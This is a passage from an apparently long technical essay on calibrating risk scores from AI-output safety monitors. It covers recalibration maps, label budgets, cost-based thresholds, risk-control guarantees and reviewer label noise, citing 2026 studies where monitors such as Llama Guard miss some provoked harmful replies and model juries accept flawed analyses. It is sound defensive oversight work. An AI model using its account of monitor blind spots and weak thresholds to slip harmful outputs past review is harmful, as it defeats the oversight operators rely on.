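Here y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The intercept b can correct for a wrong base rate. If a scorer is calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, setting a = 1 and b = −ln 999 ≈ −6.9 gives exactly the Bayes' rule correction for the invented month's traffic.

Platt scaling assumes that the line really is straight. That would be true if, for example, the log-odds scores of harmful and of harmless outputs each followed a bell curve and both curves had the same width. It isn't true of the queue:

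| Score | Log-odds of score | Share harmful | Log-odds of harm | Platt's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 10% | −2.20 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 40% | −0.41 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 73% | 1.01 | 79% |

The slope is 1.83 between the lower two points and 0.91 between the upper two, so no straight line passes through all three. The best fit has a = 1.28 and b = −2.45. It is far better than the raw scores but six percentage points too low in the middle band, and more labels of the same kind won't fix that.

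With few labels, the operator probably won't notice the problem. An estimate from 50 labels in the middle band has a standard error of seven percentage points, which is larger than the error in the fit. The fit can also fail if every harmful output in a small sample happens to score above every harmless one, because the log loss then keeps falling as a grows and the map turns into a jump from 0 to 1. Platt addressed this by softening the labels. With N harmful examples, each counts as (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so the target for five examples is 0.86.

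Extending the line beyond the labelled scores is riskier still. The 998,000 unflagged outputs have an average score of 0.0004, which the map fitted to the queue turns into about 0.000004. The map therefore predicts 4 misses among the unflagged outputs instead of 400. The operator needs some labels from random audits, with the sampling weights described earlier, before using the map below the flagging threshold.

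### Temperature scaling

Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised a simpler map in 2017, after finding that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident. It divides the log-odds by a single number T, called the temperature:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−logit(s)/T))

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them away. The method has only one number to fit, so it needs the fewest labels, but it assumes that the scorer's only error is too much or too little confidence on both sides of 0.5.

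That assumption fails badly in the invented queue. All three scores are above 0.5, and no positive temperature T can move them below it, but the true rates in the lower two bands are 10% and 40%. The log loss is lowest as T goes to infinity, which gives every output a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor choice for a scorer whose main problem is the wrong base rate, however many labels there are.

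### Binning and isotonic regression

In histogram binning, the operator divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of labelled outputs in its bin that are harmful. With the three bands as bins, 0.60 becomes 0.10, 0.80 becomes 0.40 and 0.95 becomes 0.73. The method assumes no particular curve, but it does assume that outputs in the same bin are about equally likely to be harmful. Wide bins hide differences between outputs, and narrow bins contain few labels.

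Binning can also reverse the order of two bins by chance. With only 10 labels in each bin, there is about a 4% chance that the middle bin looks more harmful than the top one. Isotonic regression prevents this by fitting the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labels. The fit also determines the bins. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied this method to classifier scores in 2002.

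The standard algorithm sorts the labelled outputs by score and merges neighbours whose labels are in the wrong order. Take five outputs with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, from the lowest score to the highest. The third label is higher than the fourth, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, and the result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. In the invented queue, the three rates already rise with the score, so isotonic regression passes through all three points.

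The small example also shows how isotonic regression fails, because it gives the highest-scoring output a probability of 1 based on a single label. If the few highest-scoring outputs in the sample are all harmful, isotonic regression treats any output with a score that high as certainly harmful. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 1,000 labels, while isotonic regression was as good or better with more.

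Beta calibration, which Meelis Kull and colleagues published in 2017, lies between the two. It has three numbers to fit:

p = σ(a·ln s + b·ln(1 − s) + c)

Setting b = −a gives Platt scaling. Separate values let the map bend differently near 0 and near 1. With a = 5.37, b = −0.36 and c = 0.22, the map passes through all three points in the queue. Three adjustable numbers can usually fit three points, so this isn't evidence that the curve is right. The curve extrapolates even worse than Platt's line and would predict practically no misses among the unflagged outputs.

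### How many labels a band needs

If reviewers label n random outputs from a band in which a share p is harmful, the standard error of their estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the top band:

| Labels in the top band | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 points | 61% to 86% |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 67% to 79% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 68% to 78% |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels. In the last row, reviewers have read every output in the band, but some uncertainty remains because the operator will use the map on next month's outputs.

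If the operator drew 150 labels at random from the queue, only 22 or 23 would come from the top band, and the standard error there would be about nine points. Taking 50 from each band gives a more precise map in the top band, but the operator then needs to weight the bands by size when estimating anything about the whole queue.

A parametric map such as Platt's uses all the labels to fit every part of the curve, so its estimates vary less than the separate rates in each bin, but it introduces the six-point error in the middle band. That error is probably worth accepting with 150 labels, but it isn't with all 2,000, because the standard error in the middle band is then only 1.9 points.

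### Ranking stays the same

Platt's map is strictly increasing when a is positive, so it preserves the order of the scorer's outputs and leaves measures of discrimination such as AUROC unchanged.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function, so it can assign the same probability to outputs with different raw scores. If 300 outputs have a corrected probability of 73% and the next 700 are tied at 40%, a reviewer with time for 500 would read the first 300 and then have to choose 200 of the tied 700. The simplest solution is to sort by the corrected probability and use the raw score to break ties.

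Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested calibration methods on language models that rate text on a five-point scale. Across the methods, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. The correlation could have changed under some of the methods, because they can reorder outputs.

### Refitting the scorer

A scorer built from features has a weight for each feature, and labels can change those weights. The usual method is to minimise the log loss by repeated small steps. For one labelled output, each step is

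change in weight = step size × (label − score) × activation

The limescale answer described earlier was harmless, but the scorer gave it 0.90 because of its numbered steps. The answer's label is 0, so the update lowers the weight of every active feature. The numbered-steps feature has the highest activation, 4.0, so its weight falls most, from 1.5 to 1.14 with a step size of 0.1. After the update, the answer's score is 0.45.

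Now add a harmful answer that explains in ordinary prose how to make a toxic gas. Its activation is 3.0 on household chemicals and 3.5 on toxic gases, and it has no numbered steps. The same step affects it too:

| | Original weights | After one step | Numbered-steps weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limescale answer (harmless) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Toxic gas instructions (harmful) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

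The refit puts the two answers in the right order, which no recalibration map could do. But it also lowers the harmful answer's score, because a "harmless" label doesn't show which feature made the other answer's score too high. Separating the features takes labels on many different outputs. A reviewer can supply that information directly by marking the numbered-steps feature as irrelevant to harm, as the last column shows.

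Deleting the feature would probably drop some of the 30 harmful outputs that it did most to flag from the queue. It is safer to also refit the other weights, so that features that do relate to harm can partly replace it.

Refitting needs more labels because there are more numbers to fit. The activations McKenzie and colleagues used have 8,192 entries at each token, so a simple probe has 8,192 weights and a constant. With 2,000 labels, such a probe can almost always separate harmful outputs from harmless ones perfectly, even if the labels are assigned at random. A perfect fit on the training labels is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything.

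Operators can limit this overfitting by penalising large changes from the old weights or by stopping training early. They also need to keep some labels out of the refit. A refitted scorer tends to be overconfident on the outputs it was trained on, so a recalibration map fitted to the same outputs would also be overconfident. A sensible split of the 2,000 labels might be 1,200 for fitting the weights, 400 for fitting the map and 400 for checking the result. The last 400 would include about 60 from the top band, enough for a standard error of about six points.

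### Results on probes

McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations mostly gave scores that were too low, and their calibration was especially poor on two of the six datasets. One was a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test examples, so noise may explain the result. On the other, about mental health, the probes also ranked conversations badly, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect the probes hadn't learned what counts as high stakes in that setting. A recalibration map fitted to all six datasets together would correct the average error but still be wrong on individual datasets.

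Whether scores are too high or too low also depends on the base rate. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so scores that are too low on the benchmark can still be far too high for ordinary traffic. In that case, a map that raised the scores to match the benchmark would increase the error on ordinary traffic.

McKenzie and colleagues started with a probe trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples and trained it further on examples from the dataset where they would use it. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 of these examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, better than any of the prompted language models. Starting from the synthetic data helped most when there were few new examples.

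An operator would probably need to review many more than 32 outputs to get the same improvement, because half of the 32 examples were high-stakes. Finding 16 harmful outputs takes about 53 reviews in the invented queue, but about 40,000 in a random audit of unflagged outputs. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

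In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied a harder case, with only 1 to 10 examples of the target behaviour. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, and compared balanced training sets with sets that added many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

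This is encouraging for operators, because examples labeled harmless are plentiful. However, the extra negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points on text messages, a kind of spam the probes hadn't been trained on. Tyagi and Heimersheim also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for modern language models, and they measured only ranking.

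They also had GPT-4o mini write more positive examples based on the few real ones. Doubling the positives with these synthetic examples worked about as well as doubling them with real ones. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to detect the model's writing style instead of spam.

Training of this kind usually requires a new recalibration map. In most of their probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the few positives and the many negatives equal total weight. This helps a probe learn from three examples, but it produces scores suited to data in which half of all outputs are positive. An operator who refits a risk scorer this way would have to correct the scores afterwards for the real base rate.

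### Calibrating model reviewers with few labels

Operators who use several model reviewers have to combine their verdicts before calibrating the result. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) asked in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* when there are enough human labels to fit a complex combination. The most flexible option is a table that gives each pattern of verdicts its own probability. Seven reviewers who answer yes or no can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns. The 2,000 labels from the invented queue would average about 16 per pattern, for a standard error of around 12 percentage points, and some patterns would have no labels. A weighted sum of the seven verdicts has only eight numbers to fit, seven weights and a constant.

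Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches with seven model judges on four public datasets, using five different numbers of labels for each dataset. The simpler combinations had a lower squared error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and in 11 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table did better when the researchers constructed data in which the right answer depended jointly on six judges' verdicts. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover all the patterns. Real reviewers' verdicts may interact in this way, but an operator should have evidence that they do before paying for the extra labels.

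They also estimate how many labels are needed to choose between combinations. In their analysis, the error from picking the wrong combination grows with √(ln C/n), where C is the number of combinations and n is the number of labels set aside for comparing them. Going from 21 combinations to 42 raises this error by only 11%, but halving the labels raises it by 41%.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against discarding weak judges before calibration. A judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, if the operator knows to reverse the verdict. In tests on four datasets with 38 to 174 judges, using all the judges and then applying beta calibration usually gave a lower log loss than keeping only the most accurate ones. On one dataset, the full panel reached an average log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than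 300.

The principle is sound, but those figures look too good. On another dataset, a majority vote was right only 70% of the time, yet after calibration the share of votes gave a log loss of 0.023, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 98% every time. Most likely, nearly all the labels point the same way, for example because the data list the better answer first. The calibration map could then do well while making almost no use of the judges' votes, and a result from 75 labels would be little guide to how many a real monitoring task needs.

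Subasic and colleagues tested 17 calibration methods on 62,621 ratings by four language models. The ratings covered 1,890 underlying items from five datasets, and 14 of the methods made a statistically significant improvement on the raw ratings. Their own method, streaming quantile matching, had the best overall rank. It replaces a model's rating j with

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the model's ratings at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ converts that share to the human rating at the same percentile. If 60% of the model's ratings are 4 or lower and 60% of the human ratings are 3 or lower, a model rating of 4 becomes a 3. The method keeps running counts, so it can update after every new label.

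Quantile matching suits severity scales, where an operator wants the model's ratings to be as spread out as people's. It doesn't produce calibrated probabilities, because it matches the two sets of ratings as a whole and not case by case. Even random ratings could match the human distribution perfectly. With yes-or-no labels on the invented queue, it would mark the 600 highest-scoring outputs as harmful, which is the right number, but only about 340 of them would be harmful (220 from the top band and 120 from the middle one).

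### Choosing a threshold by cost

Once an operator has calibrated probabilities, the cost rule from the first section gives the threshold. With a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 4, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The losses for the queue are:

| Outputs stopped | False alarms | Misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Top band | 80 | 380 | 1,600 |
| Top two bands | 500 | 100 | 900 |
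| All 2,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

The raw scores are all above 0.2, so an operator who trusted them would stop everything, at a loss of 1,400. Recalibration keeps the ranking the same but puts the lowest band, which is half the queue, at 10%. Letting that band through reduces the loss to 900.

Platt's less accurate map would lead to the same decision, because 13% is also well below 0.2. Its error leads to the wrong decision if a miss is 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 1.75) = 0.36, and Platt's 34% for the middle band is below it, so the band would be let through. That would result in 280 misses, which are as bad as 280 × 1.75 = 490 false alarms, while stopping the band would result in only 420 false alarms.

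Mistakes close to the threshold are common but cause fairly small losses. With 50 labels from the middle band, the estimated rate would fall below 0.36 about a third of the time, and each such mistake would lose 70 out of several hundred. With the threshold at 0.2, 50 labels from the lowest band would lead to the wrong decision less than 1% of the time. An operator should therefore collect labels where the decision is uncertain and a mistake would cause a large loss, and not try to make every part of the map equally precise.

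### Limiting false alarms

Many operators can't put a number on the harm from a miss. They may find it easier to set a limit on errors, such as stopping no more than 1% of harmless outputs. Risk control is a family of methods that use labelled outputs to choose a threshold that keeps the true error rate within such a limit, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these methods to monitors that check an answer as a model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time its signal crosses a fixed threshold. The paper's signal is low when the text looks unsafe, so the rules below reverse it to match a risk score.

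For conformal risk control, the operator takes n labelled harmless outputs and counts how many of them, k, a given threshold would flag. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit on false alarms. With 999 harmless outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 harmless outputs, no threshold that could flag anything satisfies the rule.

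The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most ε on average over all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, but it may be higher for a particular set. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

The stricter method computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and picks the lowest threshold that keeps this bound at or below ε. This guarantees that the true rate exceeds ε for at most a share δ of the labelled sets that could have been drawn. With δ = 10% and an exact binomial bound, the threshold could flag at most 5 of the 999 harmless outputs instead of 9.

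Schirmer and colleagues found that both methods kept false alarms within their limits on mathematical problems and on harmful conversations. But a limit on false alarms doesn't limit misses. The monitors caught nearly all the unsafe answers when they used a signal from a model trained to spot harm word by word. They caught less than 80% when they used Llama Guard, a general guard model, on conversations with people who were trying to provoke harmful replies.

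In the invented month, a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate would allow about seven times as many false alarms as the scorer now produces. To keep the current rate of 0.14%, the operator would need at least 714 labelled harmless outputs, drawn from all traffic and not just from the queue.

### Limiting the harm that gets through

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) controls a different error, the share of harmful outputs among those the system lets through. The paper calls the limit on this share a risk budget, α. Its setting has no human reviewers, so the system blocks any output it can't show to be safe enough.

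If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the operator could simply let through everything that scored below α. Each of those outputs would have less than an α chance of being harmful, so their average would also be below α. With uncalibrated scores, the operator can use a method called Learn Then Test. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the labels, the operator writes down a list of thresholds and the order in which to test them.
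2. For each threshold, the operator counts the labelled outputs that score below it, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
3. The operator computes the chance of finding K or fewer harmful outputs if the true share were exactly α:

   sum from k = 0 to K of C(N, k)·αᵏ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

4. If this chance is at most δ, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next one. The first failure ends the test.
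5. The operator uses the passing threshold that lets the most through. If none has passed, the system blocks everything.

Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it doesn't need the usual correction for testing many thresholds. It can approve a threshold that is too risky only if it approves the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Suppose the operator of the invented system wants to release some flagged outputs automatically, with α = 15% and δ = 10%. Reviewers label a random sample of 200 outputs from the queue, and the sample happens to match the true rates. Of the 100 labelled outputs that score below 0.7, 10 are harmful. If the true harmful share were 15%, the chance of finding 10 or fewer would be 9.9%, which is just under δ, so the 0.7 threshold passes. Of the 170 that score below 0.9, 38 are harmful, which is far too many to pass. The operator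 can therefore release only the lowest band.

With one more harmful output among the 100, the chance would have been 16%, and the system would have had to keep blocking everything. The true share of harmful outputs in the lowest band is 10%, but a sample of 100 from that band passes only 58% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 80% of the time. The guarantee protects against releasing too much, but the procedure may still fail to find a useful threshold.

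The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled outputs, it doesn't choose a threshold whose true share of harm exceeds α. The labelled outputs must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. They must also be independent of the data used to fit the scorer and list the candidate thresholds, so an operator who refits the scorer on the same labels every month and then tests the threshold on them again has no guarantee. The guarantee also assumes the labels are correct, and it no longer holds if the traffic changes.

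Messoudi and Mansar tried this on 47 combinations of a model and a dataset, each with six budgets from 5% to 50%, using between 250 and 1,051 labels per dataset to choose thresholds:

| How the threshold was chosen | Share of measured results over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Set equal to the budget | 42.0% | 7.09 points |
| Best threshold within budget on the labels | 51.7% | 1.17 points |
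| Learn Then Test | 7.8% | 0.10 points |

Many operators would naturally pick the threshold that looks best on a labelled set, as in the second row. This went over budget about half the time, though usually not by much. Learn Then Test rarely went over budget, but it found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 cases. At a budget of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

Refitting the scorer made acceptable thresholds easier to find. One small model passed in 13 of 36 cases as released and in 31 of 36 after training on about 10,000 labelled examples. After this training, its calibration was worse on one dataset, where its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.16, but its AUROC improved from 0.60 to 0.81.

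A risk budget limits the average share of released outputs that are harmful, so it can also conflict with a threshold that weighs misses against false alarms. With a budget of 25%, the operator of the invented system could release the lower two bands together, since 380 of those 1,700 outputs, or 22%, are harmful. But the middle band alone is 40% harmful. If a false alarm counts as one and a miss as four, the weighted errors total 1,600 when both bands are released, compared with 900 when only the lowest is.

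The budgets in these tests are also far too loose for ordinary traffic. Between 44% and 67% of the test examples belonged to the class the system was meant to catch, such as harmful outputs. In the invented month, only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, so an operator could let everything through and still be well within a budget of 5%. A meaningful budget for the unflagged outputs would be something like 0.05%, just above their true rate of 0.04%. At δ = 10%, the operator could show that the unflagged outputs meet this budget with a random sample of about 4,600, all labeled harmless. But a sample of that size would usually contain one or two harmful outputs. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator would need about 200,000 labels.

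## Wrong and disputed labels

Most of the calculations so far assumed that reviewers label every output correctly. But reviewers make mistakes, and they also disagree even when nobody has misread the output. Both problems are usually called label noise, which has four causes, and asking more reviewers fixes only one of them.

### Four causes of label noise

A slip is a mistake that one reviewer makes but another probably wouldn't, such as overlooking the word "never" in the limescale answer's advice never to add bleach. Tired reviewers make more slips. If several people label the same output, their slips tend to average out.

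Reviewers can also share an error. If none of ten reviewers knows the right dose of a medicine, they may all label a friendly answer as safe when it recommends a dangerous dose. Showing reviewers a risk score can cause shared errors too, because it biases them all in the same direction.

Sometimes reviewers understand an output equally well but still disagree about whether it is harmful. One may think a detailed explanation of phishing protects potential victims, while another thinks it helps scammers. Collecting more labels gives a better estimate of how many reviewers hold each view, but it doesn't settle whether the output is harmful.

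Finally, the reviewer may not see all the information they need. For example, a transcript may show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the user asked for that. More reviewers would also have to guess until the operator finds the rest of the log.

### How errors change the observed rate

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of harmful outputs (a sensitivity of 0.80) and 95% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.95). The outputs they label harmful are the harmful ones they recognise plus the harmless ones they get wrong:

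observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

For these reviewers, that is 0.05 + 0.75 × true rate. The flagged outputs in the invented month are 30% harmful, so the labels show 27.5%. The total is nearly right because two larger errors partly cancel. Reviewers miss 120 of the 600 harmful outputs and wrongly label 70 of the 1,400 harmless ones. Within bands of scores, the errors cancel less well:

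| Outputs | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flagged band | 10% | 12.5% |
| Middle flagged band | 40% | 35% |
| Top flagged band | 73% | 60% |
| Not flagged | 0.04% | 5.03% |

These reviewers' labels overstate rates below 20% and understate rates above it, so a recalibration map fitted to them is too flat. Its estimates can't go below 5% or above 80%. The operator would wrongly let the middle band through at the earlier example's threshold of 36%.

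Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the inverse of this formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the queue, this gives (0.275 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.30. The operator can also apply the correction to each band if reviewers are equally accurate in all of them, though borderline outputs are probably harder to judge. The correction changes only the estimated rates, so the operator still doesn't know which 70 harmless outputs have the wrong label.

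The correction also adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.75 increases the standard error by a third. The operator also has to estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, which adds more error. If those estimates come from 100 outputs known to be harmful and 100 known to be harmless, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the uncorrected rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 test cases rather than the 2,000 labels.

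### False labels in the random audit

A random audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains 0.4 harmful ones on average, but reviewers who mislabel 5% of harmless outputs and correctly label 80% of harmful ones would label about 50 as harmful. False "harmful" labels outnumber true ones by about 156 to 1 (0.05 × 0.9996 against 0.80 × 0.0004). Taking these labels at face value and scaling up to all 1 million unflagged outputs gives an estimate of about 50,000 misses instead of 400, so the scorer appears to catch only about 1% of harmful outputs.

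The Rogan-Gladen correction removes this bias on average but is useless in practice, because the corrected number of misses has a standard error of about 9,200 and comes out negative nearly half the time. A larger audit would reduce the random error, but the result would still depend on knowing the specificity almost exactly. An operator who assumed a specificity of 95.1% instead of 95% would estimate about 1,700 misses.

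A second opinion helps much more and adds little work, because the second reviewer only has to read the 50 or so outputs that the first one labelled harmful. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both will be wrong about a harmless output 0.25% of the time (0.05²), and both will recognise a harmful one 64% of the time. False labels then outnumber true ones by only 10 to 1. With a third reviewer, true labels outnumber false ones by about five to three, but all three will recognise a harmful output only 51% of the time.

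Errors that reviewers share remove most of this benefit. Suppose one of the five percentage points of false alarms comes from harmless security code that every reviewer mistakes for an attack, and the other four come from slips. A second reviewer then lowers the ratio of false to true labels to about 45 to 1. A third raises it to 49 to 1, because hardly any slips are left to catch and the third reviewer rejects another fifth of the true labels. However many reviewers the operator adds, about 10 false labels remain in every 1,000 audits, equivalent to some 10,000 misses that don't exist.

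Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a reference answer and had them judge other AI models' security analyses of code. One analysis claimed that null characters hidden in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. All three jurors accepted this, but the human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character and the buffer was large enough. Across the analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and most of the others as partly correct.

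A jury with models from three companies was somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest, with an accuracy of 71% instead of 66% on one model's analyses and 81% instead of 74% on another's. This is only weak evidence for mixing reviewers, because one member of the jury returned usable votes on a third of the cases or fewer. Still, reviewers with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes, and running the code can expose a mistake that all of them make.

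### The same correction for model reviewers

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to language models that judge answers as correct or incorrect. People label a small calibration set, which gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the formula then corrects the judge's verdicts on a much larger test set. One of the paper's examples is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

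The method was tried on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. The correction used human votes on a tenth of the comparisons as its calibration set and brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

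With a large enough calibration set, the corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the test set has a different true rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Several other corrections, including the popular prediction-powered inference, lack this property. It matters in the invented month, where 87% of the reviewers' "harmful" labels in the queue are right. An operator who assumed the same percentage for the random audit would expect about 44 of its 50 "harmful" labels to be right, but on average fewer than one is.

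The condition can easily fail. Lee and colleagues note that a judge's error rates may depend on the length or style of a response, and suggest estimating them separately for different groups. Reviewers of AI outputs probably have higher specificity in the audit than in the queue, because most unflagged outputs don't resemble attacks. If their specificity in the audit were 99.9% and the operator corrected with the queue's 95%, the estimated share of harmful outputs would be −6.5%. The operator would notice the error because a negative share is impossible, but a smaller mismatch would go unnoticed.

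An operator could also skip the model judge and use the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate only if both are above about 85%, even at the most favourable true rate, one half. At the invented month's base rate of 0.1%, both would have to be about 99.9%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

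The method treats human labels as the truth. An operator who wants to correct the reviewers needs a better standard, such as specialists' verdicts or planted outputs whose status is known.

### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the truth, operators often measure how well reviewers agree. The raw percentage is misleading for rare harms, because two people who label nearly everything harmless will agree nearly always. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, allows for this:

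kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each assigned their usual share of "harmful" labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two of the invented reviewers, whose errors are independent, agree on 83.8% of the queue. Each labels 27.5% of it harmful, so chance agreement is 0.275² + 0.725², or 60.1%, and kappa is 0.59. In the random audit, the same two reviewers agree on 90.5% of outputs, but almost all of that agreement is expected by chance, and kappa is 0.005. Kappa fell even though their skill didn't change, so it is unwise to compare kappas from sets with very different base rates. Kappa also doesn't measure correctness, since it would be 1 if the two reviewers made all the same errors.

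Comparisons on the same cases are more informative. On one model's security analyses, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.56 with each other, while the jury's kappa with either reviewer was about 0.15. Li and colleagues conclude that people with the same inputs agreed moderately with each other, but that the jury agreed with them much less. The comparison covers fewer than 60 cases.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows that people can agree fairly well with each other on questions where models differ from them. Three annotators and two model judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations. In the telecom conversations, all three annotators gave high scores on two safety measures, and the human scores were 3 to 6 times the judges' scores. The annotators disagreed much more on how many turns an agent took to recover from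 a speech-recognition error. In one setup, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns.

An operator may be able to correct the judges' safety scores because the human standard for safety is fairly stable. The recovery counts have no such standard, and Singh and colleagues note that rescaling can't fix an unstable target. The gap between the judges' and the humans' safety scores probably comes from an ambiguous instruction. When a customer's SIM card was locked, handing the call to a person was the safe action, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task. Clarifying the instruction might therefore help more than any formula for adjusting the scores.

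In the study's retail conversations, the human safety scores were only 1.06 to 1.75 times the judges', a smaller gap than for error rates. The agreement figures come from averages over many conversations, so people may have agreed less on individual ones. One annotator's average safety recall was 1.043, but recall can't exceed 1, so at least that score needs explaining before anyone calibrates to it.

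### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity without knowing the true labels. It works as follows:

1. Give each output a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of its reviewers who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth and estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from them.
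3. Use those estimates to recalculate every output's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, each "harmful" label multiplies an output's odds of being harmful by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and each "harmless" label multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. For the invented reviewers, these factors are 16 and 0.21. A flagged output starts at odds of 3 to 7, so one label of each kind gives it a 59% chance of being harmful, whereas a vote would be tied. An unflagged output with two "harmful" labels has only a 9% chance of being harmful. Labels from a reviewer who calls everything harmful have no effect, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

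The method has to estimate the base rate of harmful outputs and two error rates for each reviewer, so it generally needs at least three reviewers per output. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers to estimate them from (how often both say harmful, only the first does, and only the second does). With three reviewers, there are seven of each. A few hundred shared outputs from the queue would be enough, so the operator doesn't have to triple the whole workload.

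Dawid and Skene assume that reviewers' errors are independent given an output's true label. If four reviewers mistake security code for an attack and a fifth, who knows the field, calls it harmless, their method rates the fifth as unreliable and gives that person less weight on other outputs too. Including a few outputs with known answers would help to catch this.

### Disagreement as error or as information

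The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every output has one true label, and many operators assume the same. On this view, an output either breaks a written policy or doesn't, and a reviewer in the minority has probably misread the policy or the output. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements, but they add that when annotators disagree systematically, the quantity to estimate may be the distribution of their judgements.

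Other researchers regard disagreement as information about contested standards, which a majority vote discards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets of people's choices between pairs of AI responses. In one, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred the reverse. Learning this one preference separately for each annotator, from up to 16 conversations, improved predictions of that person's other choices. The gain was small, at most 1.1% in AUROC, but careless mistakes could not have produced it, because they don't repeat from one conversation to the next.

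Groups also differ on safety. In one dataset, annotators tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests, while users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) voted against refusals. An operator who pooled the two groups' labels would average two different standards.

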